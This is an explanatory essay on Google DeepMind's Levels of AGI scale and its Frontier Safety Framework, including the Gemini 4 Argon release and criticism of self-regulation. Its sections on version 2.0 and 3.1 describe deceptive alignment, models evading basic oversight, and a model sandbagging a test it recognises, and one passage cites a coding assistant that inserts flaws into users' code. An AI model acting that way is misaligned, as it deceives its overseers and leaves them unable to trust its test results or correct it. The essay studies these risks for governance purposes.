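The AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN, would bring together leading researchers and give them large computers, engineers and access to the best models. Ho and colleagues feared that it would draw safety researchers away from the companies building those models, where they may be most useful, though joint appointments could reduce that problem. Companies might also refuse access, because a visiting researcher could copy a model or learn how to rebuild it. Some work could avoid this problem. Researchers can develop tests through ordinary access to a model, and those who study a model's internal workings need its weights but may not need the newest version. National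 bodies such as the UK's AISI now do some of this research, but they don't pool resources in a single international laboratory as CERN does.

### AGI as a range of levels

Any international regulator would have to decide which AI systems to cover. Ho and colleagues expected this to be difficult, because models that had been at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. In *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, November 2023), eight Google DeepMind researchers, including Dafoe and Legg, proposed a scale that might help. It classifies AI systems by performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they can do).

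| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo | None |
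| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

A model is compared only with people who have the skill in question, so its English essays are judged against those of literate, fluent speakers. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks. Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at Level 1 as of September 2023, a rating now long out of date, because it was still only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, though it was already Competent at short essays and simple programming.

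Morris and colleagues treated AGI as a range partly because they reviewed nine existing definitions and found that people were often talking about different stages. Two researchers had argued that the language models of 2023 were already AGI, which fits the Emerging level. OpenAI's definition, a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, is closer to Level 4. Legg, who coined the term independently in 2001, had meant something like the Competent level. Morris and colleagues also hoped their scale would help people discuss AGI, as the levels of driving automation had helped them discuss self-driving cars.

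Treating AGI as a single threshold could also distract policymakers from risks that come earlier. Morris and colleagues expected widespread job losses at the Expert level and thought extreme risks were most likely to emerge at the top two levels. They also separated ability from autonomy, the extent to which a system acts without human direction. A company may build a very capable system but choose to use it only as a tool or a consultant.

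### The trouble with measuring it

The main objection is that nobody can apply the scale reliably without an agreed set of tasks. Morris and colleagues accepted this, but did not say which tasks should count or what share of them a system must pass, and left the design of a benchmark to a wider group. It is easier to show that a system falls short of a level, since this only requires finding things that people can typically do and the system can't.

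The generality half of the grid is especially crude. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the original for offering only "narrow" and "general". Their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), proposes five degrees of generality. A system that does well on a third of human tasks fits neither column well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a further concern about who controls the scale. There is no set procedure for revising the levels, and the choice of benchmarks remains tied to the laboratory that wrote the levels. Google DeepMind would have an obvious interest in the result if governments ever attached rules to a level.

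In March 2026, Morris, Dafoe and Legg returned to the problem with Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026). They wrote in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that there was still no clear framework for measuring progress, and proposed testing ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, with unpublished tasks that an independent party would check. This would partly answer the worry about control. But they compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, so a system's percentile on these tests would not translate directly into one of the 2023 levels.

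The company has used the levels in its safety work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines its scope by Level 4, which it calls "Exceptional AGI". Its co-authors include Ho, Dafoe and Legg. They thought it plausible that developers would build powerful AI systems by 2030, and left the new risks of superintelligence for later work. In *Position*, a revised version of the 2023 paper, Morris and colleagues replaced "Virtuoso" with "Exceptional", citing Shah and colleagues for the term.

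To prevent misuse, however, the company tests for particular dangerous abilities and adds protections if it finds them, whatever the system's level. This makes sense because two systems at the same level can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Morris and colleagues gave the example of a model that becomes very good at chemical engineering before it is any good at ethical reasoning. Shah and colleagues left structural risks out of their plan, as Shevlane and colleagues had in 2023.

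## How the work fed into Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a year after the paper by Shevlane and colleagues. In that paper, they said companies should act on worrying test results but did not specify how bad a result had to be to require action. The Framework sets thresholds and attaches safeguards to them.

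Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that his team's work on evaluations led to the Framework. In the announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that it built on the company's research into evaluating critical capabilities. They described the tests on Gemini 1.0, including the method for estimating how close a model is to succeeding and the professional forecasts. They did not name the 2023 paper, so the Framework's link to the Gemini tests is better documented than its link to that paper.

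In the announcement, Anca Dragan and colleagues credited a Frontier Safety Team with developing the tests and coordinating work on the Framework across the company. Dafoe's title two months later was Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, which suggests a close connection to that team, but the announcement doesn't place it under him. Dragan, the first signatory, leads the company's technical work on safety and alignment. The Framework was probably a joint product of her researchers and Dafoe's group.

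### What else pushed Google towards a framework

In July 2023 Google and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test models before release, to protect the models' weights, and to report publicly on what the models could do. Later that month Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety. Dafoe's team helped set up the Forum's AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research.

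Two competitors published thresholds before DeepMind did. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework in December. Both tied stronger safeguards to higher levels of dangerous ability. Between the two releases, the UK government held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and asked the main developers to publish their safety policies beforehand. The government's guidance recommended an approach called responsible capability scaling, which Dragan and colleagues said DeepMind's Framework followed.

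The Framework came out four days before the next summit opened in Seoul. Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, as the campaign group PauseAI recounts in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. The signatories agreed to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk in time for a third summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind released version 2.0 about a week before the Paris summit. The summits explain the timing of the first two versions rather well but less of their content, since the governments left each company to choose its own thresholds and tests.

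Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) gives most of the credit to this wider discussion. A footnote lists the UK guidance, Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, the Forum's technical reports and the work of METR (formerly ARC Evals). The 2023 paper is not in the footnotes. However, Google refers readers to the 2025 safety plan by Shah and colleagues, which Ho and Dafoe co-wrote, for details of its safeguards. By then Google also had a legal reason to have a framework, because a California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish one.

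### How the Framework works

To set a Critical Capability Level (CCL), Google's staff identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum abilities it would need to do so. A model with those abilities may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody adds safeguards.

Version 3.1 has CCLs for two groups of risk. The misuse group covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The other group covers models that speed up or automate AI research, which could leave society less able to manage AI. Several of these subjects, including cyber-offence, persuasion and AI development, were on the 2023 list of dangerous capabilities. Long-horizon planning and political strategy have no CCLs of their own, although Google considers general abilities such as reasoning and tool use.

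The CCLs describe in words, without numbers, how much capability is too much. A model reaches the one for cyberattacks, for example, if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Shevlane and colleagues had given numbers for an extreme risk, but the Framework has no figure for "severe", so two careful people could disagree about whether the same test results show that a model has reached the level.

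Google tests a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. It gives the model tools and extra computing power to draw out its abilities, and compares the results with an alert threshold set a little below each CCL. The gap is meant to allow for progress between full assessments. Google does another full assessment of later versions if they seem much more capable and the increase could undermine the case that they are safe.

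When a model crosses an alert threshold, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did for cyberattacks in 2025, staff examine how close it is to the CCL and prepare a response, usually by adding safeguards. If they judge that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, they may instead move the alert threshold. That is reasonable when a test proves too easy, but it also means a warning doesn't commit the company to much.

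The safeguards consist of security measures and deployment measures. Security measures protect the weights from theft and tampering, because a thief could remove any restrictions Google had trained into the model. Deployment measures limit what people can do with the model, or what it can do by itself. They include training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, checking users' identities and closing accounts. Once a model reaches a CCL, staff must also write a safety case, an argument, supported by evidence, that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal body reviews the safety case before the model is released.

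Google ranks security on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, based on the strength of the attackers it should stop. The CCLs for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation call for "Security Level 2+", which is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google accepts that states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but argues that defenders could adapt after a theft and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. Shevlane and colleagues had wanted developers to guard against states too.

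The Framework recommends higher security for AI research, with Level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress and Level 4 for one that can do the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities at about the same cost. Google adds that the whole field must adopt Level 4. This is close to Dafoe's view of competition, since one company's precautions do little if a thief can steal an equally capable model from a careless rival. The Framework also includes structural risk, which both the 2023 paper and the 2025 safety plan had left out, but only as something that AI-driven research could make worse.

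### What changed between versions

Version 1.0 had CCLs in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Dragan and colleagues called it exploratory, said existing models did not yet pose the risks, and planned to have it fully working by early 2025.

In February 2025, version 2.0 added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that its developers did not intend. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, treats deceptive alignment and misuse as the document's two main subjects. Google DeepMind (2025) was exploring automated monitoring to detect signs of deceptive reasoning, though it did not expect monitoring to be enough if models became much better at such reasoning. The company said it would aim to inform governments if a model reached a CCL and posed a serious risk to the public that safeguards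 had not dealt with.

Version 3.0, released in September 2025, added the CCL for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind (2025) described this as a response to models with powerful manipulative abilities, which its researchers had been testing for since Gemini 1.0. The level remains exploratory in version 3.1, and Google warns that it may change substantially.

Version 3.1, from April 2026, introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that would be significant but not severe. The two so far cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, and stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the first if it gives people with low or medium resources enough help to create a material risk of a CBRN attack. It reaches the second if it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model "significantly undermining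 human control". When a model reaches either level, Google assesses the remaining risk but does not have to write a safety case.

The second TCL makes the biggest change to how misalignment is handled. Version 3.0 treated misalignment as a separate, exploratory area, while version 3.1 combines it with AI research and gives it a regular procedure. Google can also pass a model at this level if it finds the model very unlikely to have the relevant harmful inclinations. That finding would rest on an alignment evaluation, which Shevlane and colleagues did not yet trust for very capable models.

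### The 2023 advice and what Google does now

Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most powerful model when it came out in autumn 2026, shows how the company applies these rules. The table compares the paper's main recommendations with version 3.1 and with Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| Advice in 2023 | Framework, version 3.1 | Argon report |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or delay training if results are worrying | No rule on pausing | Covers safety measures in training |
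| Review the risks before release | An internal body must accept the remaining risk | Assesses Argon against the CCLs and tests its safeguards |
| Share results, some of them before release | Aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks, with no promise to publish | Published in the month of the general release |
| Secure the model, even against governments | Recommends a security level for each CCL | Misuse chapters test limits on use, not protection of the weights |
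| Have outsiders test the model | Optional | Independent tests for CBRN, cyberattacks and manipulation |
| Test before risky internal use | Only for AI research and misalignment | Assesses automation of AI research and loss of control |

The biggest departure concerns training. Under version 3.1, the company needs adequate security to continue developing a model that reaches a CCL, but the deployment safeguards apply only to the model's use. Inadequate security could in principle make further training unacceptable, but the Framework has no instruction to stop. The Seoul commitments were stricter, because signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

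The rules for internal use are also narrower than the paper's advice. A model that could greatly help a hacker needs no extra deployment safeguards while only Google's employees use it, because Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by insiders. Models that reach the levels for AI research or stealth do need a review before high-risk internal use, such as building security infrastructure or automating research. This requirement covers the paper's example of a coding assistant that inserts flaws into its users' code, provided Google has noticed that the model has reached one of those levels.

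Google may notice an acceleration late, because a model reaches the first CCL for AI research only when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has already become substantially faster than before. The alert threshold is supposed to give earlier notice. Google can also use its own rate of progress as evidence, which is sensible because no outside group is likely to try harder to speed up Google's research. For Argon, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it did find that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

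By contrast, the company did more outside testing and publishing for Argon than its rules require. Google DeepMind now publishes safety reports on its frontier models, and had already published a Framework report on Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers examined Argon in all three misuse areas. The assessment of CBRN risks also considered whether the model could recognise a test and deliberately underperform, one of the limitations Shevlane and colleagues had described.

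### Cyberattacks and the release of Argon

Cyber-offence has had the most visible effect on a Google release of any ability on the 2023 list. After the list, Gemini 1.0 was tested for hacking ability, and cyber-offence then became a Critical Capability Level (CCL).

On 30 September 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2026), Google's chief AI architect, presented the new model in *Gemini 4 Argon* as suited to programming, office work and cyber defence. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Google released it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, to avoid misuse by hackers. Kavukcuoglu wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google also gave the US government early access.

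*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the experts got the model without the usual guardrails through the Fairwind Program. The program was meant to give defenders a head start. Google said that Argon had already found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use around the world. The same skill would be valuable to an attacker, so the company had to choose its first users carefully.

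This release fits the Framework whether or not Argon had reached the cyber CCL. A model at that level needs a safety case before general release, but Google may add safeguards earlier, and a small private release counts as less risky than a public one. Google can also give a model to a few trusted testers before completing the full assessment, if the internal body accepts the risk. Google said it restricted the release because of concerns about hackers, and the newspaper's account does not link the restriction to a CCL or to biological weapons. However, the company did test Argon's safeguards against both cyberattacks and chemical and biological harm.

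The general release followed on 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Staged release was Dafoe's main answer to the problem of elicitation, but a thirteen-day stage is short for that purpose. Google could still restrict Argon later, and it may have learned much from its own tests before September.

Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach to Argon's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Dragan had also signed the Framework's announcement in 2024, with Dafoe and Helen King. Dafoe and King did not sign the Argon post, and Dragan's co-signatory was Raluca Ada Popa, a computer-security researcher. The change is some evidence of who speaks publicly about Gemini's safety, but little evidence of who works on it.

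### A company that judges its own models

The most serious criticism of the Framework is that Google writes the thresholds, runs the tests, decides whether the results are acceptable and then sells the model. Version 3.1 assigns this decision to "the appropriate governance function", but Google does not name that body or its members. The chapter on governance is a single paragraph. Outside experts and governments may advise, but nobody outside the company can use the Framework to stop a release.

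The tests for acceptable risk also give Google a lot of discretion. When a model could help with misuse, Google may consider whether a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add less risk. This reasoning is sound for a single decision, since attackers could use the other model anyway. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. Dafoe's own theory predicts this competitive pressure, and Google has written it into its safety rules.

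Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as a breach of the promises Google had made to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google later released a six-page model card, which an AI governance expert called "meager". A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion of a broken commitment was "inaccurate", and that a fuller technical report would come with the final version of the model.

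That report came out in mid-2025, after the public had been using the model for months. Google's defence depends on treating the earlier release as unfinished. PauseAI, which campaigns against the development of more powerful AI, rejected this defence and accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. The group is hardly neutral, but its complaint about timing is hard to dismiss, because a safety report is much less useful to outsiders if they can't read it before the company makes its decision, or at least soon afterwards. Google did better with Argon, whose report came out in the same month as the general release.

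In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe replied to this sort of criticism by saying that governance has to be layered. On this view, a company's own rules are one layer among several, and the Framework is a first draft of a standard that the industry could come to share. Version 3.1 supports his reading to some extent, since Google repeatedly writes that its measures will do much less good unless other developers adopt them. But it was easier to excuse the Framework as a first draft in 2024 than it is in 2026, after three revisions. His reply also works only if other layers exist, and most of them have been voluntary promises by the same companies.

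The latest additions are voluntary too. The day before Google announced Argon, Sundar Pichai and other technology executives signed an accord at the White House pledging to police the risks of their own AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The US government has also set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release. An independent auditor could check whether Google follows its own Framework, which outsiders have had no good way to do. The check would be stronger if the auditor could also question the thresholds and publish its disagreements.
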